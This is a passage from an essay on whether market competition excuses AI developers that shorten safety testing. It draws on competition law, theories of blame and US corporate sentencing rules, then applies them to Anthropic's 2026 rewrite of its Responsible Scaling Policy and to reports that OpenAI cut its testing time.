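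Governments can allow competitors to restrain themselves jointly. In 1983 Germany's Federal Cartel Office let the country's steel mesh producers form a "structural crisis cartel" to reduce their capacity. The cartel lasted until 1988 and could set delivery quotas and, for the first two years, prices. But the approval has to come from the right authority. According to a headnote to one of the mesh cases in the BAILII legal database, a national government's encouragement of anticompetitive conduct is irrelevant under European rules. The Court of First Instance also held that assurances from European Commission officials did not bind the Commission if the officials had no power to give them. Informal encouragement from a minister would therefore be poor protection for developers that paused together.

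Claassen and Gerbrandy want competition law to allow agreements that serve the public if regulators and parliaments can control them. Otherwise a few companies would make decisions that affect everyone without answering to anyone. This matters for AI because a joint pause could protect the leading developers from newcomers as easily as it could protect the public from their models. Their article describes European law in 2018, and regulators may have become more flexible since. They also trace how American antitrust law came to concentrate on economic welfare, so a joint delay could meet similar objections in the United States.

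A developer can fairly blame competition law for the lack of a private pact with its rivals, but not for its decision to cut tests, because any company may delay its own release without asking anyone. The legal obstacle to a pact also makes Heath's condition more reasonable, since the main way left for companies to slow down together is to ask the government for a common rule or for permission to cooperate. That permission would be unlikely to arrive in the two weeks before a rival's launch, so a company that expected a race should have applied for it well before then.

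## Reducing the blame without lowering the standard

A developer that prepared for a race, or asked legislators for a rule that would have eased it, may deserve less blame for cutting its tests than one that did neither. But people who blame a developer less can come to think that its shortened tests were good enough. Silver and Garofalo have a similar worry that if the hostility of the market excused companies in general, companies would still have duties "in some academic sense", but the duties would make no practical difference.

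That doesn't follow, because blame is not the only consequence of breaking a duty. A company that nobody blames may still have to compensate people, finish the work it skipped and do better next time. Critics can avoid overlooking these consequences by answering four questions about a release separately.

1. What did the safety standard require?
2. Did the developer meet it?
3. How much blame does the developer deserve?
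4. What does it owe in repair?

The developer's losses have no bearing on the first question, so whoever answers it should do so before hearing about the developer's finances, if possible. The developer's promises should be recorded separately. If the standard required six weeks and the developer promised eight but ran only two, it fell four weeks short of the standard and six weeks short of its promise.

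### Difficulty and sacrifice

In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) argues that how much blame a person deserves depends partly on how difficult it would have been to act well and how much they would have had to sacrifice.

An act can be easy to do and still require a large sacrifice, like paying a debt with one's last savings. Waiting six weeks would have been easy for the chief executive in the eight-week case, since she only had to leave the release order unsent, but competition made it expensive. Her company's accounts are therefore better evidence in her defense than a description of how tense the meeting was.

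A sacrifice counts for less when the danger to other people is greater, as with the company that had four months of money left. Difficulty doesn't always reduce blame. If a chief executive finds waiting almost unbearable because she cares so much about beating her rival, she is no less to blame, since the difficulty comes from the attitude that people are blaming her for.

### Rules for acting and rules for judging

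The legal philosopher Meir Dan-Cohen explained in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) how judges might show mercy without weakening the law. Conduct rules are for the public, while decision rules govern how officials treat people who break them. He imagined a society with "acoustic separation", in which the public hears only conduct rules and officials hear only decision rules. The public would hear "do not steal", and judges would hear that they should spare a thief who gave in to a terrible threat. Such a thief would receive mercy, but nobody deciding whether to resist a threat could count on it.

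No real society can keep its officials' leniency that secret, and it is harder than usual in the AI industry, where the few leading companies watch one another closely and employ lawyers to read every ruling. If regulators or critics excuse one developer, the others will soon know. Secrecy would be wrong anyway, because people are entitled to know how officials will judge them.

A better answer is to judge developers by rules that do no harm when developers know about them. One test of such a rule is whether the public would be glad if every developer planned to benefit from it. American sentencing law comes close to passing this test.

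### Economic pressure in American sentencing

The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges consult when sentencing offenders. From 1987, one of its policy statements, §5K2.12, allowed a lower sentence for someone who had acted under serious coercion, blackmail or duress that didn't amount to a complete defence. The 2013 text, *Coercion and Duress*, ordinarily required a threat of physical injury, substantial damage to property or something similar, resulting from another person's unlawful action or a natural emergency.

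This was more generous than the English law of duress, which doesn't cover threats to property. But the policy statement ruled out reductions for personal financial difficulties and for "economic pressures upon a trade or business". The chief executive would not have qualified, because her rival's launch was lawful and the pressure was economic. According to an earlier version of the statement, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Coercion and Duress* (2001), the Commission had considered economic hardship as a ground for a reduction and rejected it. An appeal court's opinion on FindLaw treats hardship and financial distress as forbidden reasons for a lower sentence.

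The ban mattered mainly to individuals, because the guidelines have a separate chapter for organisations, and the manual's other provisions apply to organisations only where that chapter refers to them. So §5K2.12 is better evidence of how American law treated executives who pleaded market pressure than of how it treated their companies.

In November 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission deleted §5K2.12 along with the other "departures", its listed grounds for sentencing outside the recommended range. Judges had relied on departures less and less since 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. In its *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025), the Commission explains that it meant the change to be "outcome neutral" and that judges may still rely on the facts that used to support a departure.

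This leaves the status of economic pressure slightly unclear. A defence lawyer can argue that the express ban has gone, and a prosecutor can reply that the Commission didn't intend to change any outcomes. The prosecutor's reading seems closer to the Commission's purpose, because nothing in its explanation suggests that it had become more willing to accept economic pressure as a reason for leniency.

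At the same time, the Commission deleted a related provision on "lesser harms", which had allowed a reduced sentence for some people who committed a crime to avoid what they thought was a greater harm, as in a mercy killing. It gave no reduction to someone who passed defence secrets to a hostile power because he thought his government's policies were misguided, since society's interest in deterring him was no weaker. A chief executive who wrongly believed that her company had to stay ahead for everyone's good would have had a similar problem, because her competitors probably believe the same about their own companies and still need to be deterred.

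### A company's culpability score

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out a points system that judges use to work out many corporate fines. The system applies only to crimes, and breaking a voluntary promise to test for eight weeks isn't one. So suppose the chief executive's company sold its model to the American military under a contract that required eight weeks of testing. The company tested for two weeks but certified that it had done all eight, and a court convicted it of fraud.

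The score starts at 5 points. The company has 1,200 employees and its chief executive took part, which adds 4. If it had 5,000 employees, her involvement would have added 5, because the Commission regards misconduct by the managers of a large, professional organisation as more of a breach of trust. A similar past offence, a violation of a court order and obstruction of justice would each add more points, but the company has done none of these, so its score is 9.

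The judge next sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Gain includes the money a company saves by not testing a product as required. Suppose the company saved $4 million on tests and made $16 million in extra profit by delivering before its rival. If the $20 million total is the largest of the three amounts, the judge multiplies it by a minimum and a maximum multiplier that depend on the score.

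| What the company did | Points subtracted | Score | Range of the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied the facts at trial and lost | 0 | 9 | $36–72 million |
| Admitted the crime and cooperated once investigators contacted it | 2 | 7 | $28–56 million |
| Reported itself promptly, before exposure was imminent, then cooperated and accepted responsibility | 5 | 4 | $16–32 million |
| Did the same, and had an effective compliance programme that caught the crime | 8 | 1 | $4–8 million |

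The last row is hard to qualify for. A company normally loses the 3 points for its compliance programme if a senior manager took part in the crime. It can keep them only if the people who run the programme report directly to the board, the programme found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody who runs the programme was involved.

No row gives credit for the rival's launch, and citing it may even increase the fine. If the chief executive testifies that a six-week delay would have cost $16 million in profit, she helps prosecutors calculate what the company gained by not waiting. The judge can still consider the circumstances of the crime when setting the fine, so the chief executive may mention the competition, but she can't expect a set reduction for it.

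Developers can safely know about these credits in advance. If a company sets up a compliance programme only to get a discount, the public still gets the programme. If it could earn credit by showing how close its rivals were, it would have a reason to collect evidence about them and much less reason to prepare for them. Credit for lobbying, which Heath's condition would allow, is also safe to announce in advance if the company lobbied for a rule that would bind it too.

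Few convicted companies earn much credit. Federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. The Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* covers the 36 whose fines judges worked out under these rules. None had reported itself, 15 had cooperated, 14 had only accepted responsibility and 7 had done none of these. Watnik (2023), writing in a compliance journal, cites the Commission's thirty-year review, in which 10.4 per cent of convicted organisations had a compliance programme but only 11, or 0.5 per cent, received a lower culpability score for it. The data leave out companies whose programmes prevented crimes or whose early reports persuaded prosecutors not to charge them, so these figures don't prove that the incentives fail.

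The points system doesn't measure moral blame exactly. If Nelkin is right, a company that faced ruin deserves less blame than one that wanted a bigger bonus pool, but both get the same score. That inaccuracy seems acceptable for the sake of a rule that everyone can read. Critics outside court can say that the desperate company deserves less blame and still support the same fine.

### Repair comes first

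Judges decide on compensation before they calculate a fine, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission says that money spent repairing harm isn't punishment. If a company can't afford both, the judge must reduce the fine so that the victims are paid first. The judge also adds to the fine any gain that the company hasn't spent on repairing the harm. Even the company in the last row of the table would therefore give up its $20 million, on top of a fine of $4–8 million.

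At this stage, a judge may reduce a fine that a company close to failure can't pay, but by no more than is needed to avoid seriously endangering its survival. The judge may also let the company compensate victims in instalments. The danger of bankruptcy thus affects what the company can pay, but not its culpability points.

A company may have to repair a wrong before anyone has been hurt. A court can order it to reduce the risk that its crime will cause harm later, for example by recalling a product. If the future harm can be reasonably estimated, the court may require the company to set up a trust fund to cover it. Under the Commission's guidance, community service unrelated to the offence, such as endowing a university chair, doesn't count as repair. Similarly, a developer that skipped its safety tests can't make up for it by giving money to an AI safety institute, because the untested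 model is still on sale.

### Two companies with the same breach

The answers to the four questions differ between the market leader and the struggling company described earlier only on blame. This assumes that the safety standard itself required eight weeks of testing and that the missing tests add 40 expected deaths a year.

| Question | Market leader with cash for three years | Company with cash for four months |
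|---|---|---|
| What did the standard require? | Eight weeks | Eight weeks |
| Did the company meet it? | No, it ran two | No, it ran two |
| How much blame? | Nearly all of it, since waiting would have cost 4 per cent of its customers | Somewhat less, if waiting really would have closed it |
| What does it owe? | The missing tests, a public explanation, compensation for any harm, and eight weeks on the next model | The same, with more time to pay compensation |

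The third row should give reasons instead of a number. An entry such as "Somewhat less, because its accounts show that it would have closed in June" lets another critic check whether the same is true of another company. A figure such as "60 per cent to blame" would look more exact but give the critic less information.

The missing tests are urgent for both companies, because the extra risk lasts until someone runs them and fixes the problems they reveal. The struggling company can ask for more time to pay its debts, but not to make the model safe. If it can't afford to test the model while selling it, it should restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime, even though that may put it out of business.

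### When an excuse becomes a permission

An excuse can weaken the standard even if the people who accept it agree that the developer did wrong. This happens most directly when a developer knows the excuse in advance and plans around it. Suppose regulators announce that they won't blame any company that cuts its safety tests while it has less than four months' cash. A company with five months' cash and a model almost ready to test might then delay its next fundraising. The delay breaks no rule, and once the company has less than four months' cash, it can cut the tests without being blamed.

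Excuses normally come after something has gone wrong, so a release schedule that allows shorter tests "if competition requires" is treating the excuse as a permission. So is a company whose staff no longer ask anyone to approve an exception. The best safeguard is to make sure that an excused developer doesn't keep what it gained. If it must stop selling the model until the tests are complete and hand over its profits from the early release, it has little reason to plan on being excused. Regulators can also judge each case on its evidence instead of publishing a fixed threshold for accepting the excuse.

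A standard can also slip inside a single company without anyone asking to change it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, which their design did not allow for. Each safe return gave engineers and managers more reason to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, and they recorded that judgement through official procedures. Vaughan concluded that they had gradually come to see the damage as normal and weren't knowingly gambling with lives.

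A developer might do the same by comparing each test only with the last one. If it starts with eight weeks of testing and makes each test a quarter shorter than the last, the tests shrink to 6 weeks, then 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 and 1.9. No single cut looks drastic, but after five releases more than three-quarters of the testing time has gone. The signs are that staff describe a plan as "the same as last time" and cite a past release without a disaster as proof that the shorter test was enough.

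The safeguard is to measure every release against the original eight weeks and record each shortfall as a breach, including those that deserve no blame. The record makes it possible to treat a later breach as a repeat. In American sentencing, a similar offence within the previous five years adds 2 points to a company's culpability score, and one within ten years adds 1, but only if a court or regulator made a finding against the company at the time. If the earlier offence had gone unrecorded out of sympathy, the later one would be scored as the company's first.

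Other companies can also reuse an excuse. Suppose critics partly excuse a developer that cut its tests to two weeks because it was about to go out of business. A second developer, with plenty of money, then cites the first as evidence that two weeks is now normal, and a third cites both. The warning sign is a company that relies on another's excuse without showing that it was in the same position. Critics can guard against this by stating in the same sentence that the first developer did wrong and why they blame it less. A headline saying that regulators had "cleared" the company would do more damage than the leniency itself.

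A weakness of the sentencing guidelines is that judges must consider industry practice when deciding whether a compliance programme was good enough. Falling below that practice counts against a company, but if practice slips across the whole industry, a programme that would once have looked poor may look ordinary. Judges must also consider the standards that government regulations call for, which competitors can't lower by ignoring them. An industry without such regulations has only its own practice for comparison.

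### Who may do the blaming

Silver and Garofalo raise the worry that society lacks the standing to blame companies for pressure it helped to create. That worry is relevant only to the third question. A politician who urged developers to hurry may lack the standing to condemn the chief executive, but that doesn't change what the standard required or whether the executive's company met it.

A critic's lack of standing doesn't change what the company owes the people it harmed either. Suppose the government had offered a $50 million prize to the first company to launch. The company could reasonably ask the government to pay part of the compensation, but it couldn't deny an injured person compensation because a minister had designed the prize badly.

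A government that created the pressure might find a punitive fine harder to defend than an order for compensation. Thomas, in *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals*, describes three ways to justify convicting companies. One treats criminal law as a deterrent like any other regulation, and another depends on companies being moral agents. The third, which Thomas finds the most promising, rests on what the state owes to individuals, whether or not the company is a moral agent. On that view, the government's part in creating the pressure doesn't cancel its duty to protect people from the result. It may also have to answer to them for the prize, and the simplest first step would be to change the terms so that no company was paid until it had finished its tests.

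## Two developers' decisions judged step by step

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and published its reasons. In April 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Unlike Anthropic's change, this was an accusation about existing practice, and OpenAI answered that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

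### What Anthropic changed

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes. Early versions listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each required. Anthropic adopted version 2.2 in May 2025. Under that version, if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place, it would use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If the stopgaps failed, it would withdraw the model and pause training of any equally capable model until security was good enough.

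The competitor clause, in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a careless rival reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate them.

Anthropic says it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for version 3.0 (2026) in response to a collective action problem. It fears that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises only the first.

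| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Strict safeguards, with a pause if they aren't ready | Existing safeguards, with stricter ones as recommendations to the industry |
| Effect of rivals | A careless rival may let Anthropic lower its safeguards | A clear lead, or careful rivals, may oblige Anthropic to delay |
| Duties if it relies on rivals' conduct | Admit the overall risk and press for regulation | Compare itself with rivals, explain the benefits of going ahead, and report its advocacy |
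| Who must approve | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well, if the comparison plays a major role |

Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, on changes to the policy. The approval rule in the last row is stricter than before, but the change to the starting point loosens the policy.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when competition is most likely to tempt a developer to lower its standards. The second promise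 also becomes less likely to apply as competitors are added. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, all five would be careful only about a third of the time.

### Right, forced, or a different promise

Anthropic sometimes writes as if it had no choice, saying that it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. But the reasons it gives suggest that the change was wise, not that it was forced. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) cites capability thresholds that turned out to be ambiguous, "an anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements at the higher levels that one company would find very hard to meet alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI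 Safety Pledge*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is more direct in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he presents as his own view and not the company's. He says he is "affirmatively excited" about the new policy and rejects the attitude that the change was a sad necessity. He thinks that slowing down alone would have been a bad idea "on the merits", which is a justification.

It is also a justification for rewriting a promise, which makes the case different from the chief executive's. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that the company has not lowered any existing safeguard. So in February there was no unsafe release to justify or excuse. That would change if Anthropic later released a model that the old policy would have stopped,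 and critics would have to judge that release separately.

### Whether the change was right

The old footnote relied on the marginal-risk argument, while the main argument for the new version is a lesser-evil argument. The lesser-evil argument succeeds if Anthropic's place at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its inadequately protected models would add, but Anthropic estimates neither amount.

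Anthropic does have some evidence of influence. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against bioweapons questions. It also credits the policy with making it develop stronger safeguards. But this is mostly evidence that a strict policy had influence. It gives little support to the idea that Anthropic would keep the same influence after relaxing the policy, or would have lost it by pausing.

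Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have pushed others to act. Karnofsky expects that other developers and the public would have been indifferent. He points out that Anthropic turned on its stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such uncertainty might seem to be raising a false alarm.

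Karnofsky's other argument is about Anthropic's own risk assessments, not its rivals. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want its assessments exposed to that pressure.

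This is a serious argument, because a rule that punishes honesty can make a company less honest. However, any rule that might stop a profitable product creates the same pressure, and Anthropic could have let people who don't profit from the answer make the judgement. Version 3.0 goes only part of the way, requiring outside review in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund worry that the company will largely be "grading its own homework".

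It is also doubtful that Anthropic had to go this far. It could have kept the pause as its default and relied on the footnote's escape clause if a careless rival overtook it. Karnofsky considered this option, but thought it would have given staff two incompatible plans to follow. He also thought that using the clause under present conditions would have taught other developers that they could scrap commitments without anyone raising the alarm. Even if he was right, Anthropic could have promised more than it did. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability level.

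A reasonable judge could think the rewrite was right, because the old promise included a way out, was distorting the company's assessments and might have let careless developers take the lead. Another could think the company gave up a useful commitment because of a prediction, without estimating what the commitment was worth. Which view is right depends on the missing estimates. Neither view implies that a particular release would be right, because that depends on how dangerous the model is and how careless the rivals are at the time.

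### Common practice

Anthropic can't say that everyone else had already dropped the pledge. It was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others have followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already took rivals into account. But OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than the careless rival, and Anthropic's new policy has no such requirement.

Karnofsky comes closest to the defence when he writes that he doesn't believe any frontier company will pause for long on its own because of such a policy. This prediction doesn't settle what people may fairly ask of companies. It may also come true partly because a leading developer has announced that it expects the same.

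Green's condition about encouraging others is the hardest for Anthropic to meet. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the update "as an excuse to weaken their commitments" without adding anything in return. Karnofsky hopes that they will copy the update, including its new public safety goals and its reports every three to six months on the risks of the company's models. It is not yet clear how other companies will respond. OpenAI has since announced changes to its own framework, but its announcement was about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it is not evidence that OpenAI was copying Anthropic.

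### Duress and the company's finances

Anthropic has no case for duress and doesn't claim one. Nobody threatened anyone's life, and the company had plenty of time. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two more years. An Enterprise AI World headline places the rollback "Amid Threats from the U.S. Department of Defense", but Anthropic's policy and announcement don't cite a threat as a reason. If a threat influenced the decision, people would need to know what the department demanded. A threat to Anthropic's business would still fall short of what courts require for duress.

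The argument from an insecure market depends on whether a pause would have endangered Anthropic's vital interests. Judging that requires the company's cash, revenue and funding in February 2026 and a forecast of what a pause would cost. In its explanation for the change, Anthropic gives none of these figures and doesn't say it was short of money. It writes that it put its existing safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

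The length of the pause matters as much as the company's finances. Anthropic's pauses in August 2026 suggest that it can bear a short interruption. The pause Karnofsky had in mind might have lasted years, because one of the strictest levels of security requires help from governments. Few companies, however rich, could stop developing their main product for that long. A judge could therefore reject competitive pressure as an excuse for refusing a two-month pause but take it seriously for a two-year one. Even then, the danger to the public would have to be very small for one company's survival to excuse it, because the policy concerns catastrophes on the scale of existential threats.

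Anthropic could argue that the vital interest at stake is its purpose rather than its finances. It wants to do safety research on the most advanced models, which it can't do if it falls far behind. Silver and Garofalo allow a company's purpose to count as a vital interest. But weaker safeguards would also damage that purpose, so Anthropic would need to show that delay would damage it more. This is the lesser-evil argument again, and it needs the same missing estimates.

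### Who made the promise, and to whom

Anthropic's rules required its board to approve the change in consultation with the trust. The decision took a year and went through those procedures, so it was the company's own and was not made in panic. On Sliwa's account, pressure therefore cannot excuse it. Karnofsky also personally accepts "significant responsibility" for it.

The people who assured outsiders that the old promise was firm are separately responsible for those assurances. Karnofsky writes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic claims that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another calls the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career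 decisions. Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in such claims, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what.

The missing fact is what employees told recruits. If an employee told a recruit that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did, the footnote made that untrue from the start, and competition in 2026 can't excuse a misleading assurance in 2024. If the employee explained the footnote, the recruit has a weaker complaint.

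One commenter also objects that critics have overlooked the financial interests of the change's defenders. Those interests are a reason to want the missing estimates from someone else, though they don't make the defenders' arguments wrong.

### Whether Anthropic should have seen it coming

Anthropic knew about this pressure before it made the promise. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and discussed what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for a developer that had exhausted other options, including intensive lobbying, and that told its staff, board and the authorities that it was no longer developing AI safely. Anthropic's first policy, written that year, contained a much narrower exception for an extreme emergency.

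Anthropic foresaw the pressure and wrote an exception for it, as a prudent company should. But its leaders had for years offered the pledge as evidence that they "would withstand market incentives" to rush, according to TIME as quoted by Enterprise AI World. That makes it harder for them to cite those incentives now. The founders who warned of a race and then joined it to behave better than the others have a similar difficulty. Karnofsky concedes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy if he had foreseen how people would treat later changes.

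Only some of the facts needed to apply Heath's lobbying condition are available. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's push for regulation "seems to lag behind" what its own reasoning demands, since Anthropic believes that no company can solve the problem alone. They also acknowledge the difficult political climate. The old footnote would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation, but after the rewrite it only has to report the steps it took, even if they were small. Its critics need a list of the bills it has supported and opposed, and the amendments it asked for.

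### Rewriting a promise and breaking it

Anthropic owes an explanation to people who relied on the pledge, and it has given one. It may deserve a little less blame for letting them down because the old policy allowed changes. But Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company faces consequences for walking back its promises even if they were never binding and it had a strong reason. That seems right, and competition doesn't lessen those consequences much, because the promise was about what Anthropic would do under competition.

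Changing a standard openly is better than breaking it quietly because customers, staff and governments can object before anyone is in danger, and the company doesn't have to pretend to follow it. Williams and Freund compare three options: pausing as promised, keeping the pledge while using the escape clause, and dropping the pledge openly. They prefer the third because using the clause would give Anthropic an incentive to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Changing a rule early is also better than changing it in the week when it would stop a release.

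When a company breaks its own safety rule, people can count the breach against it, but once the company rewrites the rule, the same conduct is no longer a breach. Anthropic's version log contains a small example from 2024. The company admitted that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and it then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but a five-month gap would no longer count as a lapse.

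Version 3.0 avoids part of this problem because Anthropic kept its stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company must state in its risk reports whether it meets them, and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are riskier. Anyone who thinks those recommendations set the right safety standard can still judge Anthropic by them, although the company no longer promises to meet them on its own. An honest report that it is falling short would be far more useful than a policy so loose that the company never breaks it.

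Later revisions make the direction less clear. In April 2026 Anthropic added a note that it may pause even in cases its commitments don't cover. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing", which is an intention, not a promise. Also in April, the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In July, though, it stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. It also clarified that a model doesn't cross the threshold that triggers its promises to delay merely by offsetting a slowdown in progress from other causes. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define. If it keeps adjusting the threshold as its models approach it, critics will have good reason to suspect that the lead condition will never apply.

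### OpenAI's shorter tests

OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report by denying that its testing had become worse. If its newer tests check as much in days as the old ones did in months, it met the same safety standard in less time and doesn't need to cite competition as a justification. The case therefore depends on what the testers still checked, which can't be determined from the length of the tests.

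Suppose a full set of tests takes 2,000 hours of work. Ten people working 40 hours a week would need five weeks, and 100 people would need two and a half days. Automation could shorten that further. But some tests can't run side by side. An outside expert may need a week to learn how a new model behaves before she can think of questions that expose its weaknesses, and hiring nine more experts won't shorten that week. So cutting testing time from months to days could be harmless for automated tests but damaging for exploratory ones.

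Critics would also have to compare similar releases. A developer might reasonably spend months testing its first model of a new kind and days testing a minor update to a model it has already tested. A fall in testing time is much more worrying if both releases are major new models.

If the shorter tests did check less, the other questions apply. The table gives the likely answer to each and the evidence that would settle it.

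| Question | Likely answer if OpenAI checked less | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did rivals' conduct make it right? | Only if the dropped tests mattered little, or a delay would have led to something worse | A list of the dropped tests and what later tests found |
| Was it common practice? | Perhaps, but that wouldn't make a dangerous cut right | How long rivals tested comparable models |
| Was it duress? | No, unless someone threatened life or safety | Nothing likely to change the answer |
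| Did an insecure market excuse it? | Only if a delay of weeks threatened the company's survival | Its accounts and forecasts from early 2025 |
| Who can claim an excuse? | The testers, more easily than whoever set the deadlines | Who chose the dates, who objected, and what reply they got |
| Did OpenAI bring it on itself? | Yes, if it could have started earlier or hired more testers | When each model was ready for testing |
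| How much blame is left? | Most of it, if the company could have afforded to wait | Whether it ran the missing tests after release |

OpenAI's own competitor clause doesn't justify the decision in the first row. The clause, published in April 2025, the same month as the newspaper report, requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI instead claimed that its testing had become more efficient, which implies that it had not lowered them. To use competition as a defence, it would have to admit that it had checked less.

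Later events are weak evidence of what happened in 2025. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests, which is good evidence that its tests could stop a release by then. But the company may have improved the tests in the meantime, or they may have been good enough all along.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, there is nothing to excuse, though the company should still publish enough detail for outsiders to check it. If OpenAI dropped important tests, it did wrong, and without evidence that it faced ruin, competitive pressure would reduce the blame very little. The question could be settled with records OpenAI would normally keep: the list of planned tests for each model, the date each test finished, and the model's release date.
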